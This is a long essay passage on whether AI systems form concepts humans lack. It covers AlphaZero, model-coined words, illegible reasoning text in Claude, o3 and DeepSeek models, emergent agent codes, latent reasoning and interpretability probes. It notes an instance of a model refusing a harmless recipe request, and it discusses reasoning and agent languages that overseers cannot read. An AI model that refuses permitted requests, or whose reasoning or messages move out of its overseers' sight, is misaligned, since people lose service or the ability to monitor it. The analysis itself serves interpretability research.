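The novelty test passes both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and compares the positions that come up in them. This is narrower than testing whether people have a concept, because a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely arises in tournaments. The grandmasters missed most of the moves when they first saw the puzzles, which is better evidence of novelty.

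### Teaching four champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or explanations, and didn't tell them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

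| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which doesn't match its own counts.) Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

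Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low. It would be at least 0.3 if calculated from the published counts with the 13 concepts treated as separate observations. The gain would still be more than twice the error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the result is less certain than the published error suggests.

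The study also can't show exactly what the players learned. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who search for hidden ideas anyway. The study included a comparison group for the network students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but none for the grandmasters. Having a few players study unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have made the result much easier to interpret.

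One of the concepts illustrates what was new. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the second plan "not natural", but improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

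Chess players already know each idea here, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues say the combination is new, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They suspect that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and isn't tied to human habits about which ideas suit which positions. If that fully explains the difference, AlphaZero may just be weighing familiar concepts differently. But if the direction picks out a kind of position that players have never grouped together, it is a concept they lacked. The student networks' improvement on unseen examples favours the second reading, since the examples must have had something learnable in common.

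### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they learned in the study. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, much as Cappelen and Dever imagined with "gloobish". Kim also co-wrote both AlphaZero studies.

One argument for using new words is that familiar labels mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Because of the label, people may assume that the unit matches the human concept of sentiment. An unfamiliar word would remind them that the unit probably differs from that concept in ways they haven't found yet.

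Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words might be able to describe any concept at length, but say this would be hopelessly clumsy. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one each time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but the paper's title is stronger than its argument, because a concept that English can express in a paragraph isn't beyond our existing vocabulary.

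The method adds one token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, the researchers had Google's model Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word so that asking for a response "you think is" that word led to high-scoring answers. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely" that word, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" that word. In the second case, it responded to a request for a tiramisu recipe by refusing to provide unsafe recipes. The gap in scores is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4, but it suggests that the word had captured something of Gemma's own standard, which nobody had put into words.

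In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to define the new words. They had trained each word on answers with a particular property, such as being one sentence long or flattering the user, without describing the property to the model. They asked the model for synonyms, put each synonym in place of the new word and measured the effect. To get longer definitions, they asked the model twelve questions about the word and had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction.

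In the results below, 0 is the model's usual behaviour and 100 matches the training examples.

| Property | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Overuses "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refuses | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |

On average, the long definitions worked nearly as well as the new words, but a definition can work without being accurate. For example, the definition for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with a random string of characters. A random string would be a wrong answer, but an answer doesn't have to be random to be wrong.

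Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for an early version of the one-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. English speakers don't associate "lack" with brevity, but they already understand brevity and can learn this use of the word as they would learn slang.

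The researchers chose all seven properties in advance and could describe each in a few words. The results therefore show that a model can often define a concept people already have, but not that it could define one like AlphaZero's, for which there is no description to check the answer against. A further experiment came a little closer to testing this by training a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to its standard answer. The word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the model saw five examples instead. English has no everyday word for this property, though a sentence is enough to describe it.

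In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram took the list of numbers that makes an image generator draw a cat in a party hat, and gradually changed it. The pictures soon stopped showing cats, and many showed shapes that have no common name. This is weak evidence that the generator has unfamiliar concepts, because it may draw an in-between image without treating what it shows as a category. A paint shop can similarly mix any shade between two named ones without having a concept of each.

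### A proof that people can check but not yet follow

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that it might be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Alpöge's own account sounds more like ordinary mathematical work. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began in a simpler setting, steered the search towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and got an important suggestion from Claude near the end. But he published no paper in ordinary mathematical prose,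 and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "I can't produce anything readable anyway". *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, says mathematicians must also understand it before the institute pays.

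### Lacking a concept and being unable to learn it

Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, and it may take years before anybody understands this one. Showing that people could never understand it would require different evidence from showing that they haven't so far. The same is true of AlphaZero's concepts.

Schut and colleagues designed their study to find concepts that people lacked but could learn. They showed grandmasters only concepts that a student network could pick up from examples, so their success doesn't show that people could learn every concept in AlphaZero. The 97.6 per cent of candidates they discarded aren't evidence that people couldn't learn some concepts, because they include useless candidates and probably others that the earlier version of AlphaZero already knew.

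The filter is also an imperfect guide to what people can learn, since the student had the same design as its teacher. The two concepts on which grandmasters did worse after the lesson had both passed the filter. Each stage had only four puzzles per concept, so the lower scores may be due to chance. The second set of puzzles may also have been harder. The players had limited time and could not ask questions.

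Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, to find out why their plans fail. Researchers could combine this with more time and with explanations in words. They would also need to check that the concept affects AlphaZero's play, for instance by removing its direction from the activations and seeing whether the program plays worse in positions that involve it. If strong players still did no better than before, while student networks kept learning the concept from the same examples, the concept would be a serious candidate for something a machine can learn and people can't.

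## Observed drift in what models write to themselves and to each other

AlphaZero picks its moves without writing anything, so researchers had to look for its concepts in its activations. A language model also produces text, which its makers can read. If the code claim is right and this text is becoming unreadable to people, we should see signs of it in models' reasoning text and in the messages they send each other.

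### Unreadable passages in a Claude model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) describes a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training. Older Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts.

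The most notable finding was that, in a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible when it worked on a problem for a long time. It began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, but usually went back to more ordinary language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of the long attempts at it started in language that people could follow and gradually became incomprehensible.

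The card puzzle is an extreme case. Anthropic says the model's reasoning text is generally somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped writing, but only rarely almost completely illegible. The model could also still write ordinary English when somebody else had to read the result, much as a doctor abbreviates in her own notes but writes to patients in full sentences.

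### Decoding the card puzzle

Anthropic printed an excerpt from one of these attempts without a key to the symbols. Much of it is easier to read than it looks, because the puzzle closely resembles the solitaire game FreeCell. In FreeCell, the player moves cards between columns, placing each card on one that is a rank higher and of the opposite colour, and can also park single cards in a few spare spaces called cells.

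| Expression | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2 |
| J♥→Q♠-⟸-J♦-celled | The jack of hearts can go on the queen of spades once the jack of diamonds is in a cell |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | The six of spades and the nine of hearts are in cells, and one cell is free |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts can't go into a cell because the cells are full |
| 9♥-drains-to-10♠ | The nine of hearts leaves its cell for the ten of spades |

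If this reading is right and the arrow means "move onto", then under the rules of the game it should always point to a card one rank higher and of the opposite colour. The excerpt uses the arrow for five different moves of a card, or a short run of cards, onto another card. All five are legal, whereas a random pair of cards would be legal about one time in 28.

The notation for the cells is consistent too. One card in brackets appears with "+2", two cards with "+1" and three with "FULL", so this puzzle must have three cells. When they are full, the model gives 1 as the number of cards it can move together, which matches the usual FreeCell limit of one more than the number of empty cells.

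A reader can use this key to translate whole stretches into English. In one part of the plan, roughly translated, digging out column 2 leaves the six of spades, the nine of hearts and the four of clubs in the cells. Column 6 comes next. Its nine of diamonds and eight of spades can go on the ten of clubs, but the eight of hearts needs a cell and none is free, so the plan fails. The original marks the failure with two skull emojis.

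Some expressions are harder to interpret. A "rotator-slot" is probably the last free cell, which several cards would have to use in turn, but "F-F-F-F-F" could be swearing or a run of failed ideas. Readers can't tell whether the plan was good without seeing the layout of the cards. Still, any human player would think about cards, columns, free spaces and the order of moves, so the excerpt is almost no evidence of new concepts, though it is strong evidence of an unusual format.

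### Earlier cases

Reasoning text like this appeared before Mythos 5. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers and a fixed layout, without first showing it worked examples. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek began with readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance. Perhaps mixing languages had helped a little, or perhaps any added requirement lowers performance. Either way, a model that switches to a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence isn't necessarily using a different concept.

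Later that year, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared the reasoning of 14 models, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained to imitate R1 about 3.3. Only the Claude models stayed readable. The others' reasoning became less legible on harder questions, though they tended to return to clear language for the final answer, as Mythos 5 did later. R1's score is surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, given DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's reasoning readable, and some people who have used R1 heavily say its reasoning is nearly always plain. The scores may therefore depend a good deal on the questions and the grader.

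OpenAI's o3 produced strange phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In some tests it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words made sense in context, but they were more frequent in passages where the model had got stuck in a loop.

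### Four explanations

Compression could explain part of Mythos 5's notation in the card puzzle. Developers often penalise long reasoning, and a model that leaves out articles and uses symbols can fit more steps into the same number of tokens. But the notation is not very efficient, because the model also puts hyphens between words, repeats its skulls and ends one line of thought with a long "ARGH", all of which use up tokens. It may have learned from human writing what shorthand looks like, without learning what would be shortest.

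Undirected drift explains o3's repeated words better than pressure to be brief does, since writing "disclaim" twice doesn't shorten the text. If the reward depends only on the answer, the wording can drift away from ordinary English without being corrected.

Some odd words may also be leftover habits with no function. Reinforcement learning usually rewards every part of a successful attempt, whether or not it helped. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the word "marinade" appears by chance in eight of the successful attempts and two of the failures. Attempts with the word succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall, so training makes the word more likely even though it contributed nothing.

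Finally, an old word may have taken on a new meaning. In Mythos 5's puzzle, "drains" refers to a card leaving a cell. A reader who knows only the dictionary meaning would be confused, but Mythos 5 uses the word consistently.

Editing the text can help distinguish these explanations. Deleting a strange word should change little if the word is a leftover, but should make the answers worse if it is shorthand or has a new meaning. Writing shorthand out in full should preserve the answers. Replacing a word that has a new meaning should also preserve them, but only if the replacement matches the new meaning rather than the dictionary one. If the drift is undirected, we should mainly expect separate training runs to end up with different oddities.

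In one such test, Jose found that accuracy fell by 53 per cent when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, so some of the illegible parts were probably useful. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right, which suggests that the strange style itself gives no advantage. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because cutting illegible passages may remove ordinary steps along with the odd words, and it leaves a broken text unlike what the model normally works from.

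### Is readable reasoning the default?

AI researchers disagree about what happens to reasoning text if developers don't train it to be readable. On one view, training that rewards only correct answers will change what a model's words mean, and readable text is a sign that the developer trained for it, perhaps unintentionally. R1-Zero supports this view, since its reasoning was often hard to read and DeepSeek had not trained it to be readable. Claude's readable reasoning is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because Anthropic trained directly on its models' reasoning text until Claude 4.5. After that, it still prepared new models by training them on reasoning text from older ones.

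Others argue that a model with a good start generally stays readable, and that o3 is an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other companies write something much closer to ordinary English. Some of them are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. If later OpenAI models share the words that o3 uses unusually often, OpenAI may have trained them on o3's output. People who hold this view also doubt that the oddest text is useful, and expect companies to get rid of it because it wastes tokens.

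The history of o3 complicates the argument for both sides. Its most repetitive passages seem to come largely from the safety training that followed the main reinforcement learning. Before the safety training, the model produced few such loops but already used words in new senses. The loops are therefore weak evidence of how learning to solve problems changes a model's language, and the new senses are better evidence. But even this earlier text was harder to read than text from most other companies' models, so it may not be typical.

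Both views risk being impossible to disprove. Supporters of the first can attribute any model's readable writing to pressure that its developer hasn't disclosed, and supporters of the second can attribute any model's unreadable writing to a poor starting point.

Mythos 5 belongs to a family known for readable reasoning, and it began the card puzzle in plain language. Training moved it away from plain language, so starting with readable reasoning doesn't always prevent drift. But Anthropic found the problem in only a few environments, which would be surprising if drift were inevitable. Drift probably depends on the length of the attempts and the narrowness of the task. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with a penalty for length and one without, and reward neither for readability. If only the first became hard to read, compression would be the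 likely cause.

### Why such a code isn't private

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a private language. He meant a language that nobody else could understand because its words refer to things only the speaker can know about, such as their own sensations.

Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward sign, and the man can't define "S" in other words. He concentrates on the sensation the first time and resolves to use "S" for it. The next time, nothing makes "S" the right thing to write except his impression that the sensation is the same. If whatever seems right to him is right, there is no difference between using "S" correctly and using it incorrectly, so "S" means nothing. Checking his memory against itself doesn't help, which Wittgenstein compares to buying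 several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reports is true.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends with something we simply recognise. Someone who looks up a train in a timetable has to trust his eyes, so Ayer saw no reason why the diarist shouldn't trust his memory. Defenders of Wittgenstein reply that other people and other evidence can correct someone who misreads a timetable, but nothing can correct the diarist in Wittgenstein's example.

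Saul Kripke gave the argument a wider reading in 1982. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for anything larger. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that nothing about her alone settles which rule she means, and that talk of following a rule makes sense only if a community can compare her answers with its own. Kripke allows that we can count even a man alone on an island as following rules, if he passes the tests we apply to each other. The argument therefore may not rule out a notation that one model uses by itself.

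Mythos 5's card notation passes some of these tests. If the model wrote "FULL" after two cards, it would be misusing its own notation, because the puzzle has three cells, and anyone could point out the mistake. Wittgenstein's argument, whether or not it succeeds, is about words that nobody else could check, so it doesn't apply to this notation, which describes cards on a table.

Wittgenstein describes a case that resembles reasoning text. He imagines people who talk only to themselves while going about their activities, and says that an explorer who watched and listened might be able to translate their language. Researchers are better placed than this explorer because they can rerun the same conversation with one word changed and see what the model does differently. A code can still stay secret for a long time, and a word that occurs only once may leave too little evidence to decode, but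 that doesn't make the word private in Wittgenstein's sense.

### Codes that agents invent

In the card puzzle, a single model changed its own notation. Two agents that have to cooperate can also settle on a shared code. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this, a signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several situations holds and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both win if the action suits the situation.

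With three situations and three signals, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes that always work. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800. Each pair settles on one arbitrarily, so two pairs will probably be unable to understand each other, even though both are signalling about the same ten situations. Difficulty in understanding a code is therefore poor evidence that its users have different concepts.

Agents can develop their own codes without starting from a human language. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), neural networks learned from scratch to act and communicate in a grid world, where they had to collect valuable targets or carry out actions in the right order. Their signals were arbitrary and could refer to things that weren't present. The signals also passed from one agent to another and combined parts into larger messages. These features came from the pressure to cooperate. But people designed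 the games, so the agents were signalling about targets and actions that were familiar to the designers.

Codes like this can also be translated well enough to use. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen describe an algorithm that builds a phrasebook by matching recurring pieces of the networks' messages to meanings. Simple rule-based agents using these phrasebooks communicated effectively with the original networks. By removing parts of the procedure, they also found that the codes used repetition and the order of the pieces to convey meaning.

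Language models already know English, so they have less reason to invent a language. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models learned artificial languages with no internal structure and used them in a communication game. The languages gained some structure as the models learned and used them, and two agents could communicate successfully. Passing a language from one generation of agents to the next made it easier to learn, but sometimes gave it a degenerate vocabulary unlike that of a human language. In the extreme case, a language would have one word for everything, which would make it very easy to learn but useless for communication.

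Recent models go further. In Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues' *GlossoGen* (2026), agents have to save Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that communicates in sounds and colours and has fallen ill on Earth. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by some of the same researchers, a stranger is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, while an expert doctor is on the telephone and can't see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the doctor has to give instructions quickly, or Veyru gets worse.

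*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report on the news site ummid.com, describes agents that started in English and became briefer over many rounds. One instruction began as a full sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later, and the other agent still acted on it. Nobody had asked the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that such languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to be brief, ran on strong models and could agree on conventions in a debriefing between rounds. The languages were compositional, which means each part kept its meaning in new combinations. In a made-up example, if "K3" means "press the third side", "K5" means "press the fifth side" and "M3" means "heat the third side", a newcomer can work out that "M5" means "heat the fifth side".

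New agents learned the languages just by seeing them in use, and agents on weaker models could learn a language they couldn't have invented. This is the best evidence that such a code isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because an outsider with no key can pick it up. People found the messages incomprehensible, but the results don't imply that they still would after the same amount of practice. A fair comparison would give human volunteers the transcripts the new agents saw and then ask them to treat the next patient.

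GlossoGen shows that language models can replace English with a compact format of their own, but it gives little reason to think that they also acquired new concepts. The designers chose the symptoms and treatments, and "@D8fB" replaced an instruction that an agent had earlier written in English.

### Slang in simulated towns

The company Emergence gave its agents much more freedom. They lived in simulated towns, held jobs, voted, and earned and spent a currency. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) summarises the run in which the agents' language attracted attention. Emergence ran 80 agents across eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed them. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

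Newspapers made much of the results. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that people could not understand up to half of the agents' messages. SmarterArticles relays figures by model for the first days of the runs. Human reviewers couldn't follow about 55 per cent of messages from Gemini agents, about 50 per cent from OpenAI's, over 40 per cent from Claude's and about 20 per cent from DeepSeek's. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained broadly readable.

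These percentages measure how often a reader can't follow a message, not how often the message is in code. Many of the expressions are easy to understand once someone explains them.

| Expression | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Mistral agents | The record of what you do will count for or against you later |
| name-first | Claude agents | Putting your own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it |
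| clean null | OpenAI agents | A confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence |
| cold read | The mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
| forge-smith | DeepSeek agents | An agent that builds tools for others |

A Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning that three independent reviewers ("cold hands") had checked the paper and it had improved each time. Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, compared the agents' style to *Finnegans Wake*, which would make little sense unless the agents were drawing on human writing.

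In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that the Emergence agents haven't invented an entirely new language and that nobody has shown they deliberately hid their conversations. He has spent twenty years studying how groups of simulated agents, people and language models come to share words. Some of the agents' messages were compressed, and others depended on shared metaphors. Others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything and may have been meaningless. Emergence ran each world only once, so the results show that such expressions can arise but not how reliably they do.

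Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that linguists who studied the agents found less slang and jargon when agents from different models took part. Copies of one model presumably share the same associations, so a metaphor that occurs to one is likely to make sense to the rest. But agents in the mixed world still used "cold read" 1,472 times, so an expression can catch on without a shared model.

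In a larger study, agents coined many new names, but few spread. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, followed these names through 2,557,395 messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents were more likely to adopt names they had been exposed to, and in the towns and on the social network shorter names did better. Names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions, as expected in a signalling game.

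A name for a new tool refers to something people can also identify. "Clean null" and "cold read" are closer to concepts because agents can apply them to new cases, but scientists and editors already have much the same ideas. A coinage might express a concept humans lack if people who had studied its best available definition still couldn't predict where agents would use it. Researchers could test this by blanking out the expression in half of the messages, mixing in messages that never contained it, and asking both people and other agents which ones did. If the agents found the right messages and the trained readers didn't, the definition would be incomplete.

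### Reasoning without words

Text made of tokens can drift only so far from English. Latent reasoning removes that limit by feeding activations back into the model without turning them into words. Researchers call information in this form neuralese, a name popularized by a 2017 paper on translating the messages of cooperating networks.

Normally, a model's only new input at each step is the token it just picked. Picking one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens passes on at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. The running vector behind that choice has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits in a 16-bit format, though a model can't make good use of all of them. Attention lets later positions use what each layer computed at earlier positions, but information from the last layer can get back to the first layer only through the chosen token.

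*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason for several steps without choosing words. At each of these latent steps, the model's final hidden state, the vector normally used to choose the next word, becomes its next input. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on problems with written-out steps. They then replaced the first written step with latent ones, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. Human-readable reasoning therefore guided the training, even though it had disappeared by the end.

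The results depended on the task. On school maths problems, Coconut got 34.1 per cent right, compared with 42.9 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps and 16.5 per cent for one that answered directly. On logic puzzles that required searching through chains of made-up categories, Coconut got 97 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for the model that wrote out its steps.

Hao and colleagues think Coconut does better on the puzzles because a vector can represent several possibilities at once. Suppose every wug is both a dax and a fep, but only one of these categories leads to the answer. A written step usually has to try one of them first. If the vector for "dax" is (1, 0) and the vector for "fep" is (0, 1), a latent step can be (0.5, 0.5) and keep both for the next step. When the researchers made the model switch back to words after a latent step, it did spread its probability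 over several of the possible next categories.

Hao and colleagues found something similar in a maths problem about running three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first latent state was close to the tokens "180" and "9", the two natural first results on the way to 540 (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). The phrase "180 or 9, depending on which you work out first" expresses this, though no single word does. The part they could decode was therefore a familiar idea in an unfamiliar format.

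Later work supports the claim that such a mixture is possible more clearly than the claim that it matters in practice. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with latent steps can determine whether one point in a network leads to another. It needs as many steps as there are links in the longest of the shortest paths between points. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the best known result requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. The proof shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training might not find them.

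*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that changing Coconut's latent states had little effect on its answers, and that on some tests the model relied on accidental patterns in the questions. In those cases the model was probably not reasoning in its latent states, and a state that a model doesn't use represents nothing, even if it is hard to read.

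## Turning internal states into words: the methods and their results

Latent steps and the activations behind an ordinary sentence are not in words, but researchers have several methods for putting them into words. The methods differ in what they produce and in when they introduce human vocabulary. The timing matters because researchers can't find a concept that nobody has named if they have to name it before they start searching.

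### What a full translation would contain

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes the most ambitious target, a "thought logging" system that would list as many of an AI system's propositional attitudes as possible over time. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a statement, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. The logging system would work from a description of the AI's computation, perhaps with some facts about the AI's surroundings. Ideally, it would also log the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible.

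When Claude works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, part of such a log might look like this:

| Attitude | Reason | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to give a number of legs | The prompt calls for one | States at the end of the prompt |
| Believes that the animal is a spider | It spins webs | The "spider" direction in the middle layers |
| Believes that the answer is 8 | Spiders have eight legs | Later layers that use the "spider" direction |

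Nobody can produce a complete log of this kind, for machines or for people. The Jacobian lens supplied the word "spider", but a single word doesn't show whether the model believed the animal was a spider or was only considering the possibility. A log in English would also need new words, such as "gloobish", for content that no existing word expresses.

### Probes

A researcher trains a probe on activations from texts with and without a chosen property. The usual kind multiplies the activation *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and turns the result into a probability:

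$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

In the toy model of word size, the weights are (1, 1) and the constant is −5. "Biggest", at (4, 2), therefore scores 1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent probability of being a superlative. "Big", at (3, 1), scores −1, a probability of 27 per cent.

Probes can be very accurate, as in the Othello network, but they do worse when the property doesn't lie along a straight line. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered a Llama 2 model with directions for 36 kinds of behaviour. Some behaviours changed reliably and others hardly at all. Steering worked better where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the direction. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours, so a poor result from a probe doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

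A probe can also produce a meaningless direction. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) shuffled the labels on sentences about right and wrong actions, then trained a probe on them, which still produced a direction, though an arbitrary one.

The researcher has to label the examples before the search, so the search starts from human vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that also starts from human vocabulary but allows a wider choice. It compares an activation with many candidate phrases and ranks them.

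### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and has to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad \hat h=\sum_i f_i d_i,\quad f_i\ge 0$$

Here each *d* is a direction of length 1 and each *f* is the amount of it in the activation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

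Suppose the activation is (3.1, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3.1 of the first direction and 4 of the second, which gives no error and, with λ at 0.1, a penalty of 0.71. Or it could use 5 of the third direction, which gives (3, 4), with an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5. The second total, 0.51, is lower, so training pushes the autoencoder toward this less accurate but simpler description.

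The leftover (0.1, 0) gets no label. It may be noise or it may affect the model's output, and the reconstruction error can't show which, because it measures only the leftover's size. In Claude, the answers to some questions depended mostly on word directions that accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has captured everything the model uses.

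*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the objective rewards directions that people can understand. A person or another language model labels each direction afterward, by looking at the texts where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Researchers score the label by using it to predict where the direction will be active in other text and comparing the prediction with the actual activity.

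A label can score well even if it misdescribes what a direction responds to. Suppose a direction responds to French words, and most of the French words in the test texts are in recipes. The label "French cooking" will predict the direction's activity quite well on those texts, but it will wrongly predict no activity on a French tax form.

Changing the direction is a better way to test its label. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento. They found these features using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of the model's computation. These checks take a lot of human work for each prompt, so researchers never test most labels this way.

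Sparse autoencoders are the best of these methods for finding an unfamiliar concept, because human vocabulary enters only after the search. But the labelling step can easily hide the concept, because a person or a language model will usually find a familiar phrase that roughly fits. A direction that is reliably active, affects the model's behaviour and fits none of the proposed labels would be worth a closer look.

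### Models that answer questions about activations

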